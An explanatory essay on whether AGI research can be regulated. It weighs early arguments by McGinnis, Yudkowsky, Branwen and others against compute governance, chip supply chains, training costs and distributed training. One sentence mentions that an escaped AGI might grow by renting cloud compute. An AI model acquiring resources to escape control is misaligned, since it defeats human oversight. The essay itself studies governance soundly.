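# Early verdicts that AGI could not be regulated, tested against compute governance and licensing since 2023

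## The early verdicts and the argument behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including tasks that are new to it. Between 2000 and 2014, a small number of lawyers, computer scientists and futurists asked whether governments could control the research that might lead to such a system. Most of those who considered a ban on the research thought it hopeless, and some were nearly as pessimistic about milder instruments such as licences, regulatory agencies and treaties. Governments have since tried several of these instruments or similar ones, mostly since 2023. They have restricted exports of AI chips, written computation thresholds into statutes, argued over licences for the most capable models and set up public institutes to test them. There is now evidence on many of the early writers' claims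 about what AGI research needs, what a law can define and what states will tolerate.

Relinquishment means giving up research or technology that could lead to AGI, either by choice or because a law requires it. Licensing means that an activity may begin only after an authority has approved it. Duties to register a project, report on it or let an auditor in afterwards are weaker, since the work can start without permission. Much of the early literature calls all of these "regulation", which makes some of the verdicts sound broader than the arguments behind them.

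Compute is the computing power used to build or run an AI system, and by extension the chips that supply it. Engineers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of existing proposals, put the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 at about $10^{16}$ operations per second. In a hundred days (about 8.6 million seconds) on a single job, that machine would have performed roughly $8.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

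Most present-day AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the program works through examples while a procedure measures its errors and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Training the most capable systems takes an enormous amount of compute, but it produces a file of weights that anyone with a copy can run on far less hardware than training required. A law could therefore target the ideas behind these systems, the chips, the training run or the file, and writers around 2010 were mostly thinking of the ideas.

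### AI in 2010, and the people who worried about it

Nothing that computers did in 2010 looked much like general intelligence. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, an essay for Northwestern University's law review, was impressed that computers had been able to beat the world's best chess players since 1997 and that cars had driven themselves through city traffic. He granted that chess is a completely formal system and that driving, though less predictable, is still a limited problem. The most visible use was military. American forces had ten Predator drones in service in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, admitted that they did not know how to build a machine with human-level intelligence and could not say confidently that one would arrive within a few decades. They were writing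 for the Singularity Institute, a small research group in San Francisco that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Hardware seemed much closer than software to what AGI would require. The estimates of the brain's capacity that Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed ran from $10^{14}$ operations per second (the roboticist Hans Moravec) to $10^{17}$ (the philosopher Nick Bostrom). The best supercomputer of 2012 already fell inside that range, although the two authors warned that brain operations and machine operations do not convert reliably. McGinnis expected hardware to match the brain between 2025 and 2030 if the historical trend in chips continued. In this view, the computers were nearly powerful enough, would keep getting cheaper, and would soon be everywhere, so all that was missing was an idea that anyone might have. Much of the pessimism about regulation follows from this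 view, more than the pessimists tended to say.

The literature on control was tiny. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter on AI as a global risk, reported that as of January 2006 he could find no major works on the subject to cite. In the finished chapter, published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he complained that AI researchers had no notion that anything was missing from their field. He allowed one exception, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which had a section on ethics and risks and called for more research. Lawyers had written even less. The one earlier legal article that McGinnis singled out was about whether an AI could serve as a trustee. By the end of 2014 the literature had grown somewhat. The bibliography that Sotala and Yampolskiy compiled had more than three hundred entries, but many of them concerned machine ethics, brain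 uploading or computer security. A presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional body, had also been broadly sceptical that AGI posed a serious risk.

### The case against bans

The argument began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. According to McGinnis, Joy accepted that AI could bring great benefits but thought the danger of losing control of it was greater. He called for relinquishing the technologies that might lead to that loss of control. His main proposal for doing this was an oath, modelled on the Hippocratic one, in which scientists and engineers would swear off research that could produce machines able to displace the human race.

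McGinnis raised four objections to the oath. Many scientists would refuse to swear it because they did not share Joy's forecast. Governments would stop their own scientists from honouring it because advances in computing matter so much to national defence. Private industry would reward anyone who broke it. Even scientists who swore it sincerely would have trouble keeping it, because nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will advance AI. This last objection would apply to a statute as much as to an oath, even without commercial or military pressure.

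He then turned from oaths to law, writing that either giving up AGI or only restraining AI weapons would require specific legal prohibitions, and that these were "certain to be ineffective". He gave three reasons. First, a country that gave up the technology alone would only give others an advantage, and if the United States did so, rogue states would have more reason to pursue it. Second, a global agreement would face the obstacles that nuclear disarmament had faced with Iran and North Korea, and would be harder to verify. A nuclear bomb requires relatively few technologies, but also a large infrastructure and resources that few besides states have, whereas AI has many possible routes, institutions no richer than colleges work on it, and the research "can be done in a garage". Third, for the same reason, a government would struggle to enforce a prohibition even against its own residents,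 who would be tempted by lucrative civilian uses.

McGinnis was certain that the prohibitions would fail, "at least under current technology and current geopolitics", and he repeated the proviso about technology when he discussed domestic enforcement. A later change in how people build AI could therefore make his claim false, even if his reasoning in 2010 was sound. He also inferred the cost of AGI research from the cost of AI research at the time. He did not estimate the cost of the project that finally succeeds, which is the one a ban would have to stop.

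McGinnis thought the fear of uncontrollable machines overblown. He argued that a machine which did not evolve as animals did has no built-in drive to take power, and that programmers can correct indifference to human welfare. He wanted the American government to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not turn its autonomy against people. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose the projects, much as the National Institutes of Health choose medical research, and the budget would stay modest until the programme had shown results. But he thought regulation impossible "without empowering the worst nations on earth". He saw large benefits in AI and little danger, so a rule that some could evade would do only harm in his view, which partly explains his confidence.

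In McGinnis's reading, Yudkowsky dismissed relinquishment as infeasible and favoured a hands-off government in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical document from the Singularity Institute. McGinnis agreed about relinquishment but wanted public money, while the Institute seemed to want none.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, took a far darker view of the danger than McGinnis did but reached the same conclusion about bans. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs a concentration of talent and money in one place. A majoritarian strategy needs action by most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or the states in an international organisation. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because a single holdout can undo it. Yudkowsky thought local strategies were usually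 the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than changing world politics. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, after decades of work and with luck, and he dismissed unanimous ones.

Applied to technology, the scheme yields three verdicts. Speeding up a desirable technology takes only a local strategy. Slowing down a dangerous one takes a majoritarian strategy, which is difficult. Halting or relinquishing one tends to require a unanimous strategy, which is impossible. Almost every policy since 2023 falls between "difficult" and "impossible". Yudkowsky also sketched what law might do if the majoritarian approach worked. If most researchers did not want to build dangerous AI, somebody knew how to build the safe kind, and one bad system could do only limited damage, then legislation could require researchers to publish their safety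 strategies, or penalise those whose systems caused harm. Such a law would not prevent every mistake, but it might be enough that most of the systems were safe.

He did not think we live in that world. His best guess, which he offered as an opinion and not a calculation, was that machine intelligence would advance in sharp jumps, so the first system past some critical level would settle the outcome for everyone. If so, a law that governs most projects achieves little unless it governs the first one to reach that level, and the sensible strategy is a local one, to build the first AGI and make it safe. He thought that whether one defector can cause a global catastrophe was a fact about the possible designs of minds, as far outside human control as the speed of light. He may be right about the damage one defector can do, but the number of people able to defect depends on what the work requires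 and who can obtain it.

The Institute's joint paper of 2010 is milder. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention Joy's proposal only to say that well-designed AI could also bring enormous benefits, and that those benefits, together with the competitive advantage AI confers, would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce". They do not claim that enforcement would be impossible. About a page later, they list topics worth studying, including methods of international cooperation and ways to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win.

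### The writers who wanted rules

Informed opinion had not ruled regulation out, though someone who read only McGinnis and Yudkowsky would think it had. Sotala and Yampolskiy went through the proposals one by one, and their review shows that several people who had thought about the matter for some time wanted a regulator.

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, suggested a law under which a federal board would review scientific projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. This is a licence in the terms used above, though Posner also thought that dedicated work on AI risk could wait while people gathered information. James Hughes, a sociologist, wanted state agencies to take responsibility for AGI, as they had for earlier technologies, and to cooperate across borders. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed boards modelled on those that vet university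 research on human subjects. The boards would review proposed AGI research and, depending on the danger, supervise it, limit its funding or ban it completely. They would also encourage work on safety.

According to the survey, Grant Wilson's proposal was the most detailed of the period. He wanted a new treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether AGI, or some other line of research, gave rise to a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, member states would have to regulate or even prohibit the research. He also proposed ethical oversight organisations for researchers, a mechanism for monitoring the abuse of dangerous technologies and another for overseeing scientific publications. Unlike Joy's relinquishment, any prohibition under Wilson's treaty would be temporary and would depend on a finding by experts.

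Sotala and Yampolskiy, whose survey first appeared in December 2014, did not consider relinquishment viable, because they knew of no precedent for permanently giving up such a general technology. They were "generally supportive" of regulation, however, and named it among the most promising medium-term responses, alongside technical measures such as confining an AGI or building one that only answers questions. They reasoned that states have brought many technologies under international rules, and that an AGI arms race looked like one of the worst possible outcomes. Regulation might well fail, but they supported it because an unregulated race would be worse. They did not say what the rules should be, only that the most effective approach remained unclear.

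They also set conditions that would be hard for any legislator to meet. The rules would have to apply worldwide and withstand lobbying by industries with money at stake on either side. The people regulated would also have to believe in the rules, since developers who think the fear of AGI is silly will follow only the letter of the law.

Slightly later, the American lawyer Matthew Scherer set out the difficulties most neatly in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which he wrote in 2015 and published in 2016. The paper covers AI in general rather than AGI in particular. Scherer called AI research discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure; diffuse, because the people working on one system can be in different places and countries; discrete, because separate components can come from people who never coordinated with one another; and opaque, because outsiders may be unable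 to see how a finished system works even when they take it apart. Each of these features makes it harder for a regulator to inspect work before it does harm. Scherer still proposed a public agency to certify AI systems, so he evidently thought these features made regulation difficult but not impossible.

### The five premises

The case against control, pieced together from these writers' separate remarks, has five premises. None of the writers laid out the whole case, and hardly anyone held all five premises.

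1. *Concealment.* AGI research needs so little equipment that nobody can detect or stop it. McGinnis is the plainest advocate, and the economist James Miller agreed; in his view it would be so easy to run a secret programme that most nations would violate a treaty against one. Yudkowsky and colleagues supplied what amounts to the technical ground for the premise when they wrote that AI was probably a software problem needing new insight, and that a glut of hardware might be waiting when the software came. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported the premise and then doubted it, on the ground that research at the cutting edge tends to need large investments, which a government might detect without elaborate surveillance. A few others, Anthony Berglas and Gwern Branwen among them, went as far as to ask whether restricting hardware could slow AI down.

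2. *Definition.* No workable legal line separates dangerous AGI research from ordinary computing. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt held this outright, on the ground that attempts to divide AGI from narrower AI had failed. McGinnis came near it when he said that scientists could not foresee which discoveries would matter. Sotala and Yampolskiy, for all their sympathy with regulation, conceded that there was no clear way to say what counts as dangerous AGI. The premise is independent of concealment: an inspector with free access to every laboratory in the country would still have to know which of them to close.

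3. *Competence.* Governments lack the knowledge to regulate AGI and will not attend to it in time. These are two complaints, and they can come apart. On knowledge, McGinnis wrote that government could not issue clear requirements for a friendly AI project, nor define well enough what success would look like. On attention, Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation unlikely in the near future because mainstream academics did not take the threat seriously and because legislation lags behind technology. Goertzel and Pitt suspected that it would take an "AGI Sputnik", some achievement so striking that the public and its politicians could no longer ignore the prospect. By then it might be too late, since the step from there to full AGI could take less time than the negotiation of a treaty. Hughes plainly did not share the premise, or he would not have wanted to hand AGI to agencies of the usual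 kind.

4. *Rivalry.* Military and commercial competition makes states and firms refuse restraint or evade it. More people held this than any of the others: McGinnis, the Singularity Institute's authors and Miller all did, in one form or another. Miller extended it from states to companies, each of which reasons that if it does not take a given risk, somebody else will take it first. He also thought that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear strike to stop the winner. Carl Shulman, one of the Institute's co-authors, saw a way out. The prospect of AGI is so destabilising that it might push leaders to cooperate more than they usually do, and machines could serve as treaty inspectors that see everything and report only violations, so that no state need expose its secrets. Mark Gubrud pointed the other way, since countries that automate their economies need one another less.

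5. *Single defector.* One uncontrolled project is enough for catastrophe, so partial control fails. This is Yudkowsky's premise above all, and it follows from his belief in sharp jumps. Sotala and Yampolskiy came close to it: they wrote that the refusal of even one nation to cooperate might lead to catastrophe, and that making only some AGIs safe is not enough. McGinnis did not hold it. In his essay a defector gains power over its rivals, which is bad, but the world goes on, and a friendly AI programme with a head start could help to contain whatever the others build.

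### Which conclusions need which premises

People concluded from this material that licensing AGI research would not work, that banning it would not work, and that an international agency could not police it. These conclusions do not rest on the same premises.

| Premise | Against licensing | Against a permanent ban | Against an international agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Only the honest would apply | Hidden work continues | Inspectors find nothing |
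| Definition | Nobody knows who must apply | A broad ban can do without a fine line, at a high price | Members disagree about what they have promised |
| Competence | Officials cannot judge an application | Matters little; forbidding takes less skill than judging | Matters if the agency sets technical standards |
| Rivalry | Matters if fear of falling behind keeps a state from legislating | States refuse to join, or cheat | States refuse to join, or cheat |
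| Single defector | Not needed | Makes every leak fatal | Needed only if the agency's task is to enforce a ban |

Each of the three premises (concealment, definition and competence) would be enough to defeat licensing within one country if it were entirely true. A licence is worthless if dangerous projects can avoid it by staying hidden, if nobody can state its scope, or if the official who grants it doesn't understand the application. A defender of licensing therefore has to answer all three, but doesn't have to show that any of them is entirely false. It is enough if the authority can find most of the large projects, roughly define which ones need a licence, and tell a reckless plan from a careful one more often than chance.

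The case against an international agency depends on both rivalry and concealment. It holds that states seeking an advantage will stay out or cheat, and that inspectors cannot catch the cheats. If violations were easy to see, rivalry would be less of an obstacle, because each state could restrain itself knowing that the others were doing the same. This is why McGinnis wrote so much about verification. The strength of the case also depends on what the agency is for. An agency that published standards or pooled accident reports could be useful even if half the world stayed out.

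The single-defector premise applies directly to only one of the three instruments, a permanent ban, and the early pessimists' case was strongest there. Some people drive without a licence, and some of them kill, yet licensing drivers is worthwhile because each unlicensed driver does limited damage and the total falls as more people comply. If unlicensed AGI projects were like unlicensed drivers, nobody would reject licensing just because some projects evaded it.

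Now suppose that Yudkowsky is right and one project can ruin everything. Let $k$ be the number of projects outside the rules and $q$ the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year, and treat the chances as independent. The probability of a catastrophe within $T$ years is then

$$1-(1-q)^{kT}.$$

In an invented example, twenty uncontrolled projects each have a 1 per cent chance of causing harm each year. The probability that at least one does so within ten years is about 87 per cent. If a licensing system controlled nineteen of them and, on a generous assumption, made those nineteen harmless, the probability would fall to just under 10 per cent. Licensing would greatly reduce the risk even though one project escaped control.

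A permanent ban with the same leak does much worse because it has to last. The one remaining project brings the probability to 63 per cent over a hundred years and 95 per cent over three hundred. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck one after another, where the ace of clubs turns up sooner or later. A licence only has to keep the danger down until researchers find a safer way to build AGI, after which the cautious projects can go ahead and perhaps help to guard against the rest. A permanent ban has no such end point, so a leak that never closes will eventually defeat it. A temporary prohibition of the kind Wilson had in mind is closer in this respect to a licence than to Joy's relinquishment.

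The formula may overstate the benefit of licensing. It holds $q$ and $k$ constant, whereas cheaper hardware and better methods would raise both over time. It also assumes that $q$ is small. If $q$ were 50 per cent a year, a single project outside the rules would make catastrophe almost certain within a decade (99.9 per cent), even with licensing. The single-defector premise would then be as strong an argument against licensing as it is against a ban. Where $q$ lies between those values depends largely on what an unlicensed team could assemble without being noticed, and on whether it would fit in a garage.

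## Whether AGI research can be hidden: chips, data centres and cost

McGinnis guessed that AGI research would need no more equipment than fits in a garage. Two other writers of the period, Anthony Berglas and Gwern Branwen, guessed the opposite. They wanted to control the factories that make computers rather than watch programmers.

Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, agreed with the pessimists about software. He thought that once the field came close to AGI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish building it. He based this partly on the size of the human genome. Starting from about 700 megabytes of DNA, he took the 1.5 per cent that codes for genes, guessed that a tenth of that concerns intelligence and that 1 per cent of that tenth differs between humans and chimpanzees, and arrived at 0.01 megabytes. The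 estimate is very rough, but if so little raw information separates humans from chimpanzees, a few insights might be enough to produce AGI, and laws cannot restrict who has them.

Berglas wrote that, unlike software, powerful new chips could not be made in a garage, because making them takes large investments, extremely precise machinery and teams with many specialities. He therefore proposed a moratorium on faster computers. He cited nuclear fuel as a precedent. An atomic bomb is relatively easy to build for someone who already has the plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but states control bombs fairly well because the fuel is so hard to make.

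Berglas recognised that a ban on new chips might come too late. Ordinary desktop computers could already understand speech almost as well as people, a task that he reckoned takes up well over 0.01 per cent of the brain. On that estimate, a machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop would match the whole brain, and someone could build one very soon, or assemble the equivalent from supercomputers or hijacked home computers. Ideally, then, governments would also destroy existing chips. Berglas was willing to go back to the desktop of 1990, which ran at 10 megahertz and handled most useful applications perfectly well. Sotala and Yampolskiy report in a note that he later stopped believing anyone could effectively restrict hardware or prevent AGI by other means. They don't explain why he changed his mind, though his worry about the computers already in people's homes would have been a good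 reason.

### Branwen's case for watching the factories

Branwen (2012), in *Slowing Moore's Law*, reached the same idea independently and developed it in far more detail. Moore's law is the long-running trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Branwen argued that changes in this trend affect what AI software people can create, and that the semiconductor industry is physically very centralised. States could shut down or regulate its central plants, although terrorists and other small groups could not. Branwen concluded that a state or coalition could therefore steer Moore's law.

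Branwen's main target was whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular human brain into software. Estimates of the computing speed this would need ranged from $10^{18}$ to $10^{43}$ operations per second. AGI designed from scratch might need much less, so Branwen expected slower chips to make it more likely that such an AGI would arrive before emulation. He is an odd forerunner of today's compute controls because he identified the hardware chokepoint, a stage of production controlled by so few firms or countries that a state can restrict supply there, but thought AGI might be built despite such restrictions.

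There was already strong evidence that chip manufacturing was a chokepoint. A leading chip factory, or fab, cost about \$1.5 billion in 1998, \$3 billion in 2007 and \$5 billion in 2010. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was planning one projected to cost \$26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars. Twenty manufacturers had made 130-nanometre chips, but only five remained at 22 or 20 nanometres. One Intel site had 400,000 square feet of clean rooms, and another fab drew 55 to 65 megawatts of electricity.

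Branwen argued that if regulation scattered chipmaking into small workshops, the loss of economies of scale would make chips more expensive and slow progress, which is what the regulator wanted. He also doubted that anyone could run a competitive fab in secret. Illegal drug laboratories survive because they are small and their chemistry is old, and counterfeit electronics mostly come from legitimate factories that run extra shifts. Even the American government would struggle to build a secret leading-edge fab, judging by a 2003 report from Senator Joseph Lieberman, who dismissed an openly government-owned one as expensive and likely to fall behind within one or two generations of chips.

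Branwen's best comparison was with nuclear weapons. Most people in the 1940s expected them to spread everywhere, yet only eight countries had them when he wrote, and the newcomers' bombs were crude. He concluded that states can suppress a cutting-edge technology more easily than its decades-old version. Keeping Moore's law going alone would be harder for a country than copying an old bomb, because it would have to keep improving on the world's best chips.

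One reader of Branwen's essay argued that stopping better chips would be physically easier than stopping bombs but politically harder, because the nuclear powers gained from a treaty that let them keep their arsenals, while every country that agreed to give up faster computers would lose. Branwen also doubted that China would join. This is a serious objection to the proposal, but it concerns rivalry between countries and does not refute his claim about visibility.

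Some evidence has since emerged on two other disputes. Branwen pointed to the Thai floods of October 2011, which hit a region that made a quarter of the world's hard drives and stopped a steady fall in prices. A reader replied that research had continued throughout, so prices should be back on their old trend by 2013, but they were not. The backup company Backblaze did not get back to its September 2011 cost per gigabyte until September 2013, and Branwen's own forecast for August 2014 was about 79 gigabytes per dollar, when the actual figure was 33. The floods can't be the only cause, because mergers had meanwhile reduced the industry to three manufacturers, but the effects of a disruption at a concentrated stage of production can evidently last.

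In the other dispute, over price, a reader argued that rich customers would pay ten times as much for their chips. Branwen called such a rise catastrophic, noting that the most expensive Intel processor he could find cost about \$1,050. The reader was closer to the truth, as AI companies now pay tens of thousands of dollars for a single chip and queue for more. High prices have done little to slow the largest buyers, though they have priced out people working in their garages.

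Sotala and Yampolskiy classed both hardware proposals as relinquishment and rejected them with the rest of that group for lack of a precedent. The lack of a precedent is a reason to doubt that states would agree to stop making better chips, but it is irrelevant to whether a chip factory can be hidden. On that question, their remark that advanced research tends to need detectable investments supports Branwen's answer.

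### Why training came to need so many chips

In 2012, some of the best AI research could still be done in a garage. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the present boom. Training took less than a week on two gaming graphics cards.

What changed was the discovery that the same methods keep improving as they get larger. For a language model, which learns by predicting the next piece of a text, engineers estimate the training compute $C$ with a simple rule:

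$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the program makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so training it took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

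Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that prediction error falls smoothly but slowly as compute rises. In their fit, the error is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 per cent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that developers should increase the weights and the data together. By the rule above, doubling both quadruples the compute. Small reductions in error brought large gains in what the models could do, and companies that could afford to multiply their compute again did so. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 120 times the compute used for GPT-3.

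The Singularity Institute had expected hardware to accumulate until someone had the insight needed to build AI. Developers instead found a method that can use as much hardware as anyone can supply. Their success with it does not prove that AGI needs a giant computer. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently allows general intelligence to run on far less power. But to avoid needing so much hardware, a secret project would have to find a more efficient method, and nobody is known to have found one.

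### The supply chain

Branwen pictured chip production as a bow tie, with many inputs and many uses joined by a narrow knot of fabs, and that knot is now narrower. Making an AI chip begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to project the pattern of the circuits onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that use it. In 2009 a lithography machine cost about \$40 million. ASML's extreme ultraviolet models cost several times that and fill a large room.

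Few firms can make good use of such machines. According to a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips (those below 10 nanometres) in 2019, and South Korea had the other 8 per cent. New plants in the United States have since reduced this concentration somewhat. TSMC still dominates contract chipmaking, with about 70 per cent of revenue in mid-2025, according to TrendForce, a market research firm.

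An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies supply nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix made 62 per cent of shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21 per cent and Samsung 17 per cent. These shares change from quarter to quarter, but the number of suppliers rarely does. The American company Nvidia designs most of the accelerators, the processors specialised for AI, while Google and Amazon design many of the rest for their own data centres. The supply chain ends with the data centres, where a handful of very large companies own or rent most of the capacity, and the power plants and grid connections that serve them.

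Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, built the modern argument for controls on these facts. They identified four properties that make compute useful to a regulator. It is *detectable*, because large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is *excludable*, because a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to hand over. It is *quantifiable*, because an inspector can count chips and knows how fast each one is. And its supply chain is *concentrated*. Data and algorithms have these properties to a lesser degree, because anyone can copy a file and its owner may never know.

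The claim that AGI research can be hidden assumes that nobody can detect the work and that nobody can stop it. Regulators can answer both points by detecting large concentrations of chips and denying developers access to them, but only where the work needs a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues accepted this limit, warning that small specialised models might be dangerous too and that controls on compute would miss them. They also worried about privacy and about the power such controls would give to whoever ran them, problems that Berglas did not discuss at length.

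### What a large training run takes

Take a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, roughly the size usually estimated for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Meta's engineers reported that Nvidia's H100 chips did about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second each while training Llama 3.1, a little under half of their theoretical maximum. The chips lose the rest waiting for data and for one another. The run therefore needs

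$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 1.25 \times 10^{12}\ \text{chip-seconds},$$

or about 14.5 million chip-days. A developer with 100,000 chips would finish in about 145 days. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 would have taken roughly a thousand years.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. A reasonable estimate is 1.4 kilowatts per chip once servers, networking and cooling are included, so the whole installation needs about 140 megawatts, more than twice the consumption of the fab that Branwen cited. Over 145 days it would use close to 490 gigawatt-hours. At an illustrative \$30,000 each, the chips alone cost \$3 billion. Renting them at \$2 an hour would cost about \$700 million, roughly seven times the sum that Yudkowsky thought would be hard but feasible to raise.

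Eight of these chips in McGinnis's garage would need about 11 kilowatts, already a lot for a house, and would take nearly 5,000 years to complete the same run. A college with a thousand chips would need 40 years. Anyone who wants to finish within a few months has to build or rent a facility that the electricity company, the chip supplier and probably the neighbours will notice.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operational site, with about 946 megawatts (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). The example run would occupy about 15 per cent of a site that size. If the whole site held H100s, it could finish the run in about three weeks. An observer with satellite pictures and utility records can tell that such a site exists and roughly how much computing it can do, but not whether its chips are training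 a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Finding that out requires access to the operator's records or to the machines.

Renting computing power can also make a project harder to find. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted, when discussing how an escaped AGI might grow, that Amazon and Google would rent out vast amounts of computing power by the hour. A human developer can rent it too, and then has no data centre of its own for a government to find. But the cloud company knows how many chips the developer is using and for how long, so the project can stay hidden from the government only if the company doesn't ask about it or doesn't report what it learns.

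### How long the need for chips lasts

All these figures assume the methods of one moment. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, through better network designs, better data and better training procedures. If algorithmic efficiency multiplies by $r$ each year, then the time until a project needs $F$ times fewer chips for the same result is

$$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln r}.$$

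The result depends on $r$, and estimates of it vary widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. They fitted an equation that separates the effect of bigger models and more data from the effect of the date. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of five to fourteen months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 3 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

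Text prediction is a narrow measure, though, and leaves out much of what companies now do to make a model useful after its first training. Epoch AI has since given a central estimate of a factor of 6 a year, with a range from 1, which means no progress, to 50, at which a hundredfold saving takes fourteen months. Because the range is so wide, legislators should treat 6 as a planning assumption and expect to revise it.

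Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) estimated that the compute needed to match a level of capability somebody has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. They call this catch-up progress. They tracked which models reached a given level with the least compute at successive dates, so the estimate captures everything that helps later developers, including any help from the leader's own work.

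| Chips that must suffice | Power | Years until they can do the example run's work in 145 days, at 3x a year | At 6x | At 16x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 11 kW | 8.6 | 5.3 | 3.4 |

At 60 times a year, the hundredfold saving in the middle row would take only 1.1 years. Better chips would shorten all of these times. The protection does not last for decades at any of these rates, and at the faster ones it would last barely longer than it takes to draft a statute.

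Individual models show why the estimates are so far apart. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips. The model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 on most measures, five months later and with less than a tenth of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve about 350-fold in a year. Comparing V3 with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, for which Epoch AI estimated $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, gives a rate of about 3-fold a year, or somewhat more, since V3 was the better model. Meta had chosen a simple design that took a lot of compute to train, so a rate that starts from Llama 3.1 partly measures that choice.

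Evidence also suggests that small projects benefit less than the averages imply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from earlier estimates that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding improvements from the wider literature still left the total below a hundredfold. Further experiments suggested that much of the remaining gain appears only as models grow, because newer designs make better use of extra compute than older ones. If that is right, the last row of the table does not apply directly to someone with eight chips, and a garage project would take longer to become dangerous than the headline rates suggest. The finding makes little difference for a company with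 ten thousand chips.

### Many sites instead of one

A secret developer might also split a large training run among many small buildings, but the obstacle is communication between them. In ordinary training, all the machines share their adjustments after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, each exchange is about 20 gigabytes. This would take 27 minutes over a 100-megabit internet connection, while the calculation between exchanges might take seconds.

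In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each group of machines train alone for many steps before sharing its combined adjustments with the others. Eight groups trained this way matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the example above, that would cut the average communication time to about three seconds per step.

The start-up Prime Intellect put this approach into practice in late 2024, when it trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. This took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, some 8,000 times less than the example run. In 2025 the company released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights trained by reinforcement learning, in which machines in different places attempt problems separately and the successful attempts guide the next adjustment to the weights.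 This suits scattered hardware because the machines work alone most of the time. But INTELLECT-2 began from a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained in the usual way. In 2026 the Covenant-72B project reported training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using volunteers' machines connected over the ordinary internet. By the $6ND$ rule that took $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a thousandth of the example run.

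Large companies spread their training across sites too, because no single site can get enough electricity. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft described new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, joined by dedicated optical fibre so that they could work on one job. Their success shows that distance itself is no longer much of a barrier, although these companies have money and private cables and were not trying to hide.

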